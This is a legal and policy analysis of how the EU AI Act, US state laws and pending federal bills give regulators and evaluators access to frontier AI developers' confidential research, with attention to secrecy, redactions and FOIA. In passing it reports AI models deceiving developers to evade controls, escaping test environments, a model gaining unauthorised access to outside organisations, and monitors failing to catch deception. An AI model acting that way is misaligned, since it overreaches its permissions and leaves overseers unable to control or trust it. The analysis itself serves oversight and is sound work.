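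AI regulators would find all of this harder, because only a few companies train frontier models and few people can assess them. Rotating evaluators among developers every few years would prevent loyalty to a single company, but the evaluators would take knowledge of each company's secrets to its rivals. A regulator could instead leave the resident evaluator in place and periodically send a separate team to re-examine a random sample of the same evidence. That team would be more likely to notice what the resident had stopped questioning, and could be small enough to staff from universities and other agencies.

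## Access and professional secrecy under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the kind of law that Congress has not passed. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and test the models itself. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. Everyone who handles the material must protect the developer's secrets. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

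### Documents first, then the model

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check that they are complying. For a model with systemic risk, that documentation covers training methods and evaluation results, so the Commission can request part of what a developer would call its training recipe. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines.

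Article 91 does not let officials compel interviews. The AI Office can invite a developer to a "structured dialogue" about its internal tests and safeguards, but engineers who decline to talk break no rule in this part of the Act.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, if the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can do the testing itself or appoint outside experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through an API, which lets outside software query the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

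The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out procedural rules for access. Access can extend to model weights, the computers that host the model, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. It must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must list the tools, components and conditions in a formal decision. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so that a developer cannot grant access formally but slow the tests.

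The rules let the Commission order a developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This stops the developer from learning which tests to prepare for, but if the weights later leak, the developer may have no record of who copied them.

The rules also anticipate live data feeds, and require the Commission to fix the method and duration of any real-time sharing.

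### Dates and fines

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The procedural rules followed on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). For models on the EU market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027 (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*).

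The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in late July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not change the articles on document requests, model evaluations, fines and confidentiality, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies to developers that intentionally or negligently refuse access, fail to comply with a document request, or supply misleading information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

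### Who must keep the secrets

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. The duty covers the Commission, national authorities and the private bodies that certify AI products. The US Trade Secrets Act, by contrast, does not list contractors or private auditors among those it binds.

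Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. A developer could cite the necessity rule if the Commission demanded model weights to answer a question that ordinary queries could settle. Either side could then use as evidence experiments like those of Goyal and colleagues, which measured how much access different audits need.

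The duty of secrecy still allows authorities to exchange information with one another and issue public warnings, and companies must still provide information that national criminal law requires. The Commission can also share confidential material with a foreign regulator if the two have an agreement that guarantees adequate secrecy. An American agency could receive a file this way that the developer had given only to the Commission.

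EU staff also have an older duty under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They may not disclose information covered by professional secrecy, particularly about companies' business relations and costs, even after they leave their jobs. The US Trade Secrets Act makes a knowing leak a crime, though it may not cover former officials. Article 339 sets no penalty. An EU official who leaks risks disciplinary action, and criminal liability depends largely on national law.

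The owner of a secret can seek damages from the EU if the Commission leaks it. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), an executive of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche had secretly given the Commission evidence of antitrust violations. The Commission later handed over documents that allowed the company to identify him, and failed to warn him that he risked prosecution in Switzerland. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held the Commission liable for only half of his losses because he had been careless too. The case concerned an informant's identity, but a developer could sue under the same treaty provision.

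In *Bank Austria* (2006), an EU court held that professional secrecy covers information only if a limited number of people know it, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest in keeping it secret objectively deserves protection. EU courts have since given little weight to a company's wish to conceal the details of its own unlawful conduct. If the Commission found that a developer had broken the Act by ignoring evidence of deception in a model, the developer would struggle to keep that finding secret.

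### Why the Trade Secrets Directive does not block access

Directive 2016/943 requires EU countries to give companies legal remedies against people who steal or misuse trade secrets. Article 1 preserves laws that require companies to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest, and laws that let authorities disclose what companies have submitted. Under Article 3, acquiring, using or disclosing a secret is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. A developer therefore cannot refuse a request under Article 91 of the AI Act by labelling its experiment logs trade secrets.

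Article 3 of the directive protects private parties as well as government bodies, so it covers an appointed expert who opens a developer's code under an Article 92 decision. It would not cover the expert selling that code to a competitor, because no law would require or allow the sale, and the developer could sue. The equivalent American exception protects government bodies, and it is uncertain whether it also covers a private auditor.

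The directive also protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. Unlike the American immunity, it does not limit them to telling officials and attorneys. An engineer who showed an independent evaluator evidence of a concealed hazard would have a better defence to a trade-secret claim in Europe than in California, though a court would still examine the engineer's purpose.

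### No power to enter for the model itself

Under the Act's provisions on general-purpose models, the Commission can demand the same digital access that an employee has, and it can fine a developer that refuses. These provisions do not give officials a right to enter a developer's premises, for example to inspect a model's logs.

The 2026 amendments gave officials the power to inspect AI systems, which are the products built on models. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. A frontier developer's chatbot would usually qualify. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, officials can enter the company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but only in the EU. They could therefore inspect an office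 in Dublin but not a laboratory in San Francisco.

The records of a chatbot and its model overlap, so an inspection of one could reveal much about the other. An EU court would probably object if officials used a chatbot inspection as a pretext for examining the model. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Commission told its inspectors about a second suspicion before they began searching for evidence of the first, and they then found documents relevant to the second. The Court of Justice annulled two of the Commission's inspection decisions because of this advance briefing.

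#### What EU courts require

The rules on business inspections come mostly from competition cases. In *Hoechst* (1989), a German chemical company refused to admit Commission inspectors investigating suspected price fixing. The Court of Justice held that the right to the inviolability of the home did not cover business premises, but that EU law protects companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intrusion. If a company resists, the Commission needs help from national authorities and must follow national procedures, which may require a judge's permission.

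In *Roquette Frères* (2002), another suspected price-fixing case involving a French company, the Court of Justice clarified what the national judge may check. The Commission must explain why it suspects the company and how serious the suspected violation is. The judge can refuse force that would be arbitrary or excessive, but cannot demand the Commission's evidence file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. The Court also acknowledged that the European Court of Human Rights had by then extended some protection of the home to business premises.

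Article 75a applies these limits to AI systems almost word for word. A national judge checks that coercion is "neither arbitrary nor excessive", and only the EU's own courts can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. EU law is stricter than American law in one respect, because the national judge may ask what grounds the AI Office has for its suspicion, while an American judge can approve a routine inspection under a neutral plan without any suspicion of the company.

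### What a developer can contest before complying

In the United States, an agency usually has to ask a court to enforce its subpoena before the company risks punishment. Under the AI Act, a developer that objects to an Article 92 decision has to ask the EU's General Court to annul it, and suing does not suspend the deadline. To get the deadline suspended, the developer must separately persuade a judge that the case is urgent and that its argument is serious.

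Companies sometimes win limits on how a regulator may examine the documents it demands. In 2020 Facebook challenged a Commission demand, in a competition investigation, for all documents that contained certain search terms. The General Court's president ordered that a few Commission staff examine sensitive personal documents in a virtual data room with Facebook's lawyers present, and that only relevant documents go into the file. The General Court upheld the Commission's demand in 2023, and the company appealed. An AI developer could ask for the same treatment of agent transcripts that contain users' conversations.

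The status of an Article 91 request is less clear. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first ones were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules on AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple request" but may not answer it falsely. Article 91 makes no such distinction and requires the developer to reply. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in practice the Commission would send a second request before imposing a fine. No court has decided whether a developer can challenge the first request.

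Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Companies have a limited right to silence in EU competition investigations, but no such right under US law. Under *Orkem* (1989), the Commission can require existing documents and factual answers, but cannot make a company admit that it broke the law. Legal privilege in these investigations is narrower than in the United States, because it does not cover advice from in-house lawyers. If the courts apply both rules to the AI Act, a developer could refuse to say whether its risk assessment was unlawful, but might have to hand over its in-house lawyers' analysis of that question.

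### Whether appointed experts can publish

Experts whom the European Commission appoints under Article 92 must keep sensitive information confidential and comply with Article 339 TFEU. The Commission must first check their security arrangements and can dismiss experts whose arrangements fail. Developers can object to an expert's independence but cannot veto the appointment.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This creates a problem for the most experienced evaluators, such as METR, which has had agreements with most of the largest developers. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, but a strict reading of the rule would leave the Commission with less experienced candidates.

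The rules neither give experts a right to publish nor expressly forbid them to discuss findings that contain no confidential information. However, the Commission controls the appointment and would probably expect to approve any publication. Appointed experts are closer to temporary US federal employees than to contractors or private evaluators, who can have more freedom to publish. An expert in Europe may therefore be less free than METR to publish findings, despite having more access to a model.

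Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can release a developer's information if it decides that the material is not confidential or that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. It must first give the developer a week to object. If the developer objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before releasing the information, which gives the developer time to ask a court for an emergency order. A company that fails to justify its secrecy claims document by document can lose the protection.

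In those proceedings, an accused developer may need to see another company's secrets to defend itself. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted files, and they may not share them with the developer. This resembles an American protective order, except that the Commission sets the terms.

The AI Office must publish its decisions on AI systems, but the articles on model evaluations and fines do not require publication. Someone could request an evaluation report under the EU's general law on access to documents. The courts have presumed that competition files are confidential but have refused to presume this for drug trial reports. No court has decided which approach should apply to an AI evaluation.

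### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

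In September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's cyberattacks (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)), which included the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

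The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on developers' own statements, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those statements.

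On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. There is no public record of a compulsory model evaluation or a fine under these powers.

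Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 2 exempts models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission's best counterargument is that Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. This argument is fairly strong if the developer was testing a model it meant to sell in Europe, but much weaker if the developer only ever uses the model in-house. The dispute affects access because the Commission can demand additional information under Article 91 only if it needs it to assess compliance with the Act. If no duty under the Act applied to the tests, a developer could refuse to hand over the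 test logs.

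## How US frontier AI laws and bills handle access and secrecy

Congress has passed no law like Article 91 of the EU AI Act. The frontier AI laws enacted in the US are state laws, and they rely mostly on what developers publish about themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on this approach, which requires developers to adopt and publish a safety framework. Provisions that would let outsiders read the research behind those publications appear mainly in bills rather than enacted laws.

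### State laws built on publication

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that before a developer releases or modifies a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The largest developers also send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

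SB 53 gives officials and auditors no right to inspect a developer's files. A developer must explain how it uses outside assessors, but it need not hire any. It may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. The statute does not require the developer to send that text to the state, so the attorney general would have to use ordinary investigative powers to get it. The redaction clause leaves a developer with much weaker grounds for a takings claim against SB 53 than xAI has against AB 2013, which has no such clause.

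California also exempts confidential incident reports, summaries of in-house risk and employee reports from its public-records law. State officials may share the incident and employee reports with the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. California's exemption doesn't apply to copies held by a federal agency, which would need a FOIA exemption to withhold them.

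New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Developers publish a framework, which they may redact, and report incidents to a new state office. The state rewrote the act in early 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's public-records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would seriously injure a company's competitive position. This exemption would protect the training settings in an incident report better than it would protect the bare fact that a model had escaped its test environment.

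It is less clear whether Illinois's SB 315 is in force. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 315 with the California and New York laws as state "statutes" that the federal bill is meant to displace. A federal sponsor's summary is weak evidence of a state law's status, and this one does not describe how SB 315 treats trade secrets.

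### New York's verifier bill

The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill its rules committee introduced on 29 July 2026, would amend the RAISE Act. It would require a large frontier developer to hire a third-party verifier every year to check whether the developer had followed its own framework. The verifier would see unredacted versions of everything the developer had published under the main section of the Act, all its submissions to the state, and any other material reasonably necessary for the review. From 2029, the developer could hire only state-accredited verifiers.

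The verifier would also judge whether the developer's redactions were lawful, a role METR did not have in its 2026 assessments. The verifier, not the developer, would publish a summary of the findings within 60 days, and would have to leave out anything that would jeopardise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

A developer that disagreed with the verifier about what counts as a secret would have to settle the dispute by contract or in court, at least until the state wrote regulations, which are due by July 2028. The bill bars payments that depend on the verifier's results, but it does not expressly bar contracts that let the developer approve the summary. AI companies reportedly sought terms of this kind from evaluators in 2026.

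State officials could inspect the full report on request, and the bill adds a public-records exemption for it. The exemption covers only the report, so if officials also collected the logs behind it, they would have to rely on the general trade-secret exemption for the logs. Officials could avoid most of that problem by reading the report at the developer's office without taking a copy.

### What the FRONTIER Act would open to outsiders

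Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

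The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets up two kinds of outside review. A large frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must hire an auditor annually to check that it followed its own safety framework. A very large one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Only the IVO assesses the framework's quality, so a developer could pass the audit by faithfully following a weak one.

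Both reviewers can demand records, systems, staff interviews and any other information reasonably necessary for their work. The IVO's remit explicitly covers risks from models the developer uses only in-house, which closes the gap left by laws that open research records only when a product goes on sale.

#### Security rules for reviewers

The developer may impose security rules on both reviewers, but the bill lets it restrict the auditor more. It may limit the auditor's note-taking and copying and allow reading only on the developer's premises. The bill does not require these restrictions to be reasonable, so a developer could make an auditor read 10,000 agent transcripts on site without taking notes. The auditor's best objection would be that such conditions defeat its right to timely access.

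Restrictions on an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A ban on removing model weights would easily meet that standard, but a ban on taking notes about test results probably would not. The clause oddly omits cybersecurity and national security, which are also valid reasons to restrict an IVO. A developer that wanted to isolate a set of bioweapons questions would have to justify this as protecting confidential business information.

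The bill does not make it a crime for a reviewer to leak confidential information. IVO staff would not be federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act would not normally bind them. To protect its secrets, a developer would depend on its confidentiality agreement, the Commerce Department's future regulations and the risk that a leak could lose the IVO its licence. The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk that materialises, but that immunity should not block an ordinary suit over a leaked training recipe.

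#### Redactions and the 30-day review

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of an IVO's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove material only as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal privacy or its own "risk-prevention mechanisms".

California's list has no equivalent to that final ground. A monitor that failed to notice a model's deception is a risk-prevention mechanism, so a developer might cite that ground to hide the failure even if every competitor used the same kind of monitor. The necessity test should limit this, because explaining exactly how the model evaded the monitor could help others evade it, but reporting that the monitor missed a third of cases usually would not.

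Three kinds of official can challenge a redaction as too broad: the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the US attorney general, and any state attorney general who has opted into the scheme. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to review the redaction and may read the full report in private. Neither the IVO that wrote the report nor a member of the public can start a review. The developer has no stated right to a hearing.

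The bill also doesn't specify what happens after the Under Secretary rejects a redaction. Since publishing an improperly redacted report is a violation, the attorney general could presumably sue and ask a court to order a fuller version. Even then, the developer could still redact a genuine trade secret to the extent reasonably necessary to protect it. The bill has no counterpart to the nuclear and pesticide rules that sometimes allow publication of a secret in the public interest. That omission lowers the risk of a takings claim, but readers would be no better off in a case like METR's assessment of Anthropic, where much of the evidence consisted of secrets.

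#### Who receives the full version

At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no formal chance to edit it before the government reads it. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general can also ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials. This access would give federal officials far more information than they get from the voluntary assessments of 2026.

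The bill is unclear about whether state attorneys general would receive redacted or full reports. Under one clause, those who opt in receive a redacted copy, but another lets them receive reports "pursuant to subsections (f) and (i)", which are the full reports. If a state office received a full report, the state's public-records law would govern who could read it, rather than the bill's FOIA clause.

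The bill treats other documents differently again:

| Document | Who receives the full version | Does the FOIA clause cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Annual compliance audit | Unclear, because two provisions conflict | No |
| Transparency report on a released model | The Under Secretary, if the public version has redactions | No |
| Report of a critical safety incident | The Under Secretary and state attorneys general who opt in | No |
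| Summary of risks from in-house models | The Under Secretary and state attorneys general who opt in | No |
| IVO assessment report | The Under Secretary, and the US attorney general on request | Yes, for material disclosed to the Under Secretary |

Incident reports would include some of the most sensitive findings. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft did not count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident. The July bill counts it if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer would have 72 hours to report it.

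### A refusal under the introduced text

Suppose a very large developer has an unreleased model that runs experiments for its research staff. The IVO asks for the logs from tests of whether the model tries to evade monitoring. The developer refuses because the logs would reveal how it trained the model.

The bill does not let a developer withhold the logs because they contain trade secrets, though the developer can protect those secrets by controlling how the IVO reads the logs. The developer could argue instead that the logs are not reasonably necessary to the assessment, but that is hard to maintain when the IVO must assess whether the developer's monitoring is adequate. It could also argue that the model falls outside the bill, which covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A company that uses a model to build products it sells across the country would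 probably lose that argument, but the question is closer for a model still in its first tests.

#### Is the demand a search?

The Fourth Amendment applies only if the IVO is acting for the government, and most features of the bill suggest that it is. The developer must hire an IVO and open its records, and faces penalties if it refuses. The full report goes straight to a federal official, who can also order an extra assessment at any time. The railway drug tests in *Skinner* had similar features.

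The developer chooses which licensed IVO to hire, and the IVO uses its professional judgement to decide how often to report. Those facts make the arrangement look more private, but they probably do not outweigh the compulsion and the government's access to the results, so a drafter should assume that the Fourth Amendment applies.

That would not make the demand unlawful. A request for specified logs is closer to a subpoena than to a physical entry, so it would need to be authorised, relevant and reasonably specific, and this one seems to be all three. But the same clause lets the IVO demand access to "systems" for "ongoing monitoring". If the IVO asked for a permanent login to the developer's research network, the developer would have a much stronger objection.

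#### Can the developer object first?

The bill has no procedure for contesting an IVO's demand before penalties start to accrue. Its 30-day review covers only redactions in a published report, not refusals of access. It requires "timely access upon request" without defining "timely", so even the date a violation began would be open to dispute.

The government would reply that the attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty, so a judge would hear the developer's objections before the developer paid anything. But the judge could include every day since the refusal in the penalty. A ruling that comes after the penalty has been growing for weeks may not qualify as the precompliance review that *Patel* requires.

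The developer could itself sue for a declaration that the demand was unlawful. Judges would probably disagree about whether such a suit is enough to avoid the constitutional problem, since Engelmayer and McMahon ruled in opposite ways on New York's reporting rules. A judge might avoid the problem by declining to impose penalties for the time spent on a good-faith challenge. The bill would allow this, since it sets a maximum penalty and no minimum, but the developer could not count on it.

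#### What the refusal could cost

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A 30-day refusal could cost up to $30 million. The bill does not end an access dispute after 30 days, so a year-long lawsuit would raise the maximum to $365 million. The total could be higher if a court treated refusals of separate requests as separate violations. State attorneys general who had opted in could sue for the same penalties, but not while a federal suit over the violation was pending.

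This may be too little to matter to the largest companies. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the June draft, calculates that a year-long refusal on one count would cost a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue about 1 per cent of that revenue. It suggests a daily maximum of $1 million or 0.1 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is greater. For that developer, the maximum would be $30 million a day, so a 30-day refusal could cost $900 million.

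Larger fines would discourage refusal, but they would also make the missing procedure harder to defend. The Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that a state may not set penalties so heavy that companies are afraid to challenge a law in court. A developer with $30 billion in revenue can afford to risk $30 million on a legal argument, but it might well abandon a sound objection if the risk were $900 million.

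#### What officials could do in the meantime

The IVO would have to describe the refusal in its report, so the Under Secretary would learn of it. The IVO could also refer the matter to the US attorney general, who could ask a court to order access.

The Under Secretary has no obvious way to overcome the refusal. The Under Secretary can request unredacted versions of the assessment report and its "supporting materials", but logs that the IVO never saw did not support its report. The bill also doesn't give the Under Secretary subpoena power. If the Under Secretary ordered another assessment, a second IVO would only have to make the same request.

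A developer that refused the Under Secretary directly might not face a fine. The list of violations that carry a penalty omits the subsection on federal access but includes the one that lets state attorneys general opt in, which imposes no duty on developers. This looks like a numbering mistake. The attorney general could still seek an injunction, because that remedy covers all of section 5.

Developers could also delete the logs. The bill requires them to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but not records they withheld from the IVO. Federal obstruction law might apply if someone deliberately destroyed those records, but intent would be hard to prove if an automatic schedule deleted them.

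A better clause would give the developer a few days to raise an objection with a neutral official, suspend penalties while it pursued a reasonable objection, and require the developer to preserve the logs. The bill already provides a partly similar process for a developer that receives an emergency order to stop using a model. The developer can request an expedited hearing, where the Commerce Department must justify the order, and the department must decide within 30 days of the request. Access disputes could follow a similar timetable, ideally with a decision-maker from outside the office that regulates the developer.

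### Two clauses that need redrafting

#### The FOIA exemption

The bill's FOIA clause covers assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials "disclosed to the Under Secretary pursuant to this section", meaning section 5, on IVOs. It does not protect incident reports, summaries of in-house risk or unredacted transparency reports, because these are disclosed under section 4. It also does not clearly cover IVO material that the developer gives to the attorney general.

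Section 4 of the federal bill requires a confidential way to submit incident and risk reports, and it limits access within the Commerce Department to staff who need the information. These rules do not expressly exempt the reports from FOIA. If a journalist requested an incident report, the department would probably have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold it. California exempts the equivalent reports outright. The federal bill would therefore displace California's law and give developers weaker protection for these reports.

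Arguably, part of that gap should stay open, because the public has good reason to learn that a model deceived its developer. But section 4 emphasizes confidential submission, which suggests that the drafters did not intend the gap.

The clause's wording is a separate problem. The OPEN FOIA Act requires a citation to Exemption 3's own paragraph, but the clause cites only "section 552 of title 5". Appeals courts have disagreed about how much the omission matters. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Justice* (2020), the Ninth Circuit refused to treat a spending restriction on gun-trace data as an Exemption 3 statute because it lacked the citation. Later the same month, in a case brought by the gun-control group Everytown, the Second Circuit applied the same restriction, reasoning that one Congress cannot dictate the wording of a later Congress's laws.

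The FRONTIER Act's clause is clearer than that restriction because it refers to FOIA directly and uses the word "exempt". A court following the Second Circuit would almost certainly enforce it, but one following the Ninth Circuit might not. Adding "(b)(3)" to the clause would remove the doubt.

#### The redacted audit report

The second fault concerns which version of the annual compliance audit report the Under Secretary receives. Section 4(c)(4) requires the developer to send the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and participating states "a copy of the redacted report". Section 4(c)(5) also provides for access to a redacted version on request. But section 4(f) requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under section 4 to send the Under Secretary "an unredacted copy of the publication", and the developer must publish the audit report under that section.

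A developer would argue that the specific rule on audit reports overrides the general rule on publications. The Under Secretary would reply that both rules can apply if the Under Secretary gets the redacted and unredacted versions and the other officials get only the redacted one. The Under Secretary's reading is slightly better because it gives effect to the duty in section 4(f), though it means the Under Secretary has no use for the redacted copy.

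The answer matters most for developers that are large but not very large. They have no IVO, so the compliance audit is the only outside review the bill requires of them. If officials see only the redacted version, they cannot easily tell whether a deletion protects a trade secret or hides a violation, and the 30-day review covers only redactions in IVO reports. If the Under Secretary receives the full audit report, the FOIA clause does not cover it because it is submitted under section 4. Congress should fix both provisions together.

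### The revised bill and its competitors

The July bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers about catastrophic risk disclosure, incident reports or outside audits, including duties to give auditors access to weights, training data or source code. If it passed, New York could not enforce A. 11636. The bar in the June draft was temporary (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but the July text has no end date. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

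Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that her revised version would not override stronger state laws but still sets no binding federal safety standards. If so, New York could require a verifier to examine redactions even if an IVO had already assessed the developer, and California could keep its own reporting rules. The clauses analysed above come from the July text, and it is unclear from the changes reported so far whether the revised version fixes them.

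Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Making approval depend on disclosure would strengthen the *Monsanto* defence to a takings claim, except for models that a developer never intends to release. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* and called for legislation to require them. How the law treats such monitors would depend on whether they worked for the government or a private firm.

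Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Transformer, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. As federal employees, they would be subject to the Trade Secrets Act from their first day, so the bill would not need a new offence to punish most leaks by serving staff. But their inspections would clearly be government action, so the Fourth Amendment would apply.

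Anthropic's draft bill would give the government much less of a developer's research. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to report it to the department.

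A registered evaluator that reports only imminent dangers looks less like a government agent than an IVO that sends the government a full assessment every six months. The federal government would receive fewer secrets from the registered evaluator, which lowers the risk of leaks, but officials would also have less evidence for questioning a reassuring conclusion.

The two bills also set different deadlines for urgent warnings. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that it exists. Under Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours start when the assessment is complete, so an evaluator that discovered the danger in the first week of a two-month review could apparently wait until the review was over.

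Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected policies it had advocated openly since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, the company said it would revise the bill.
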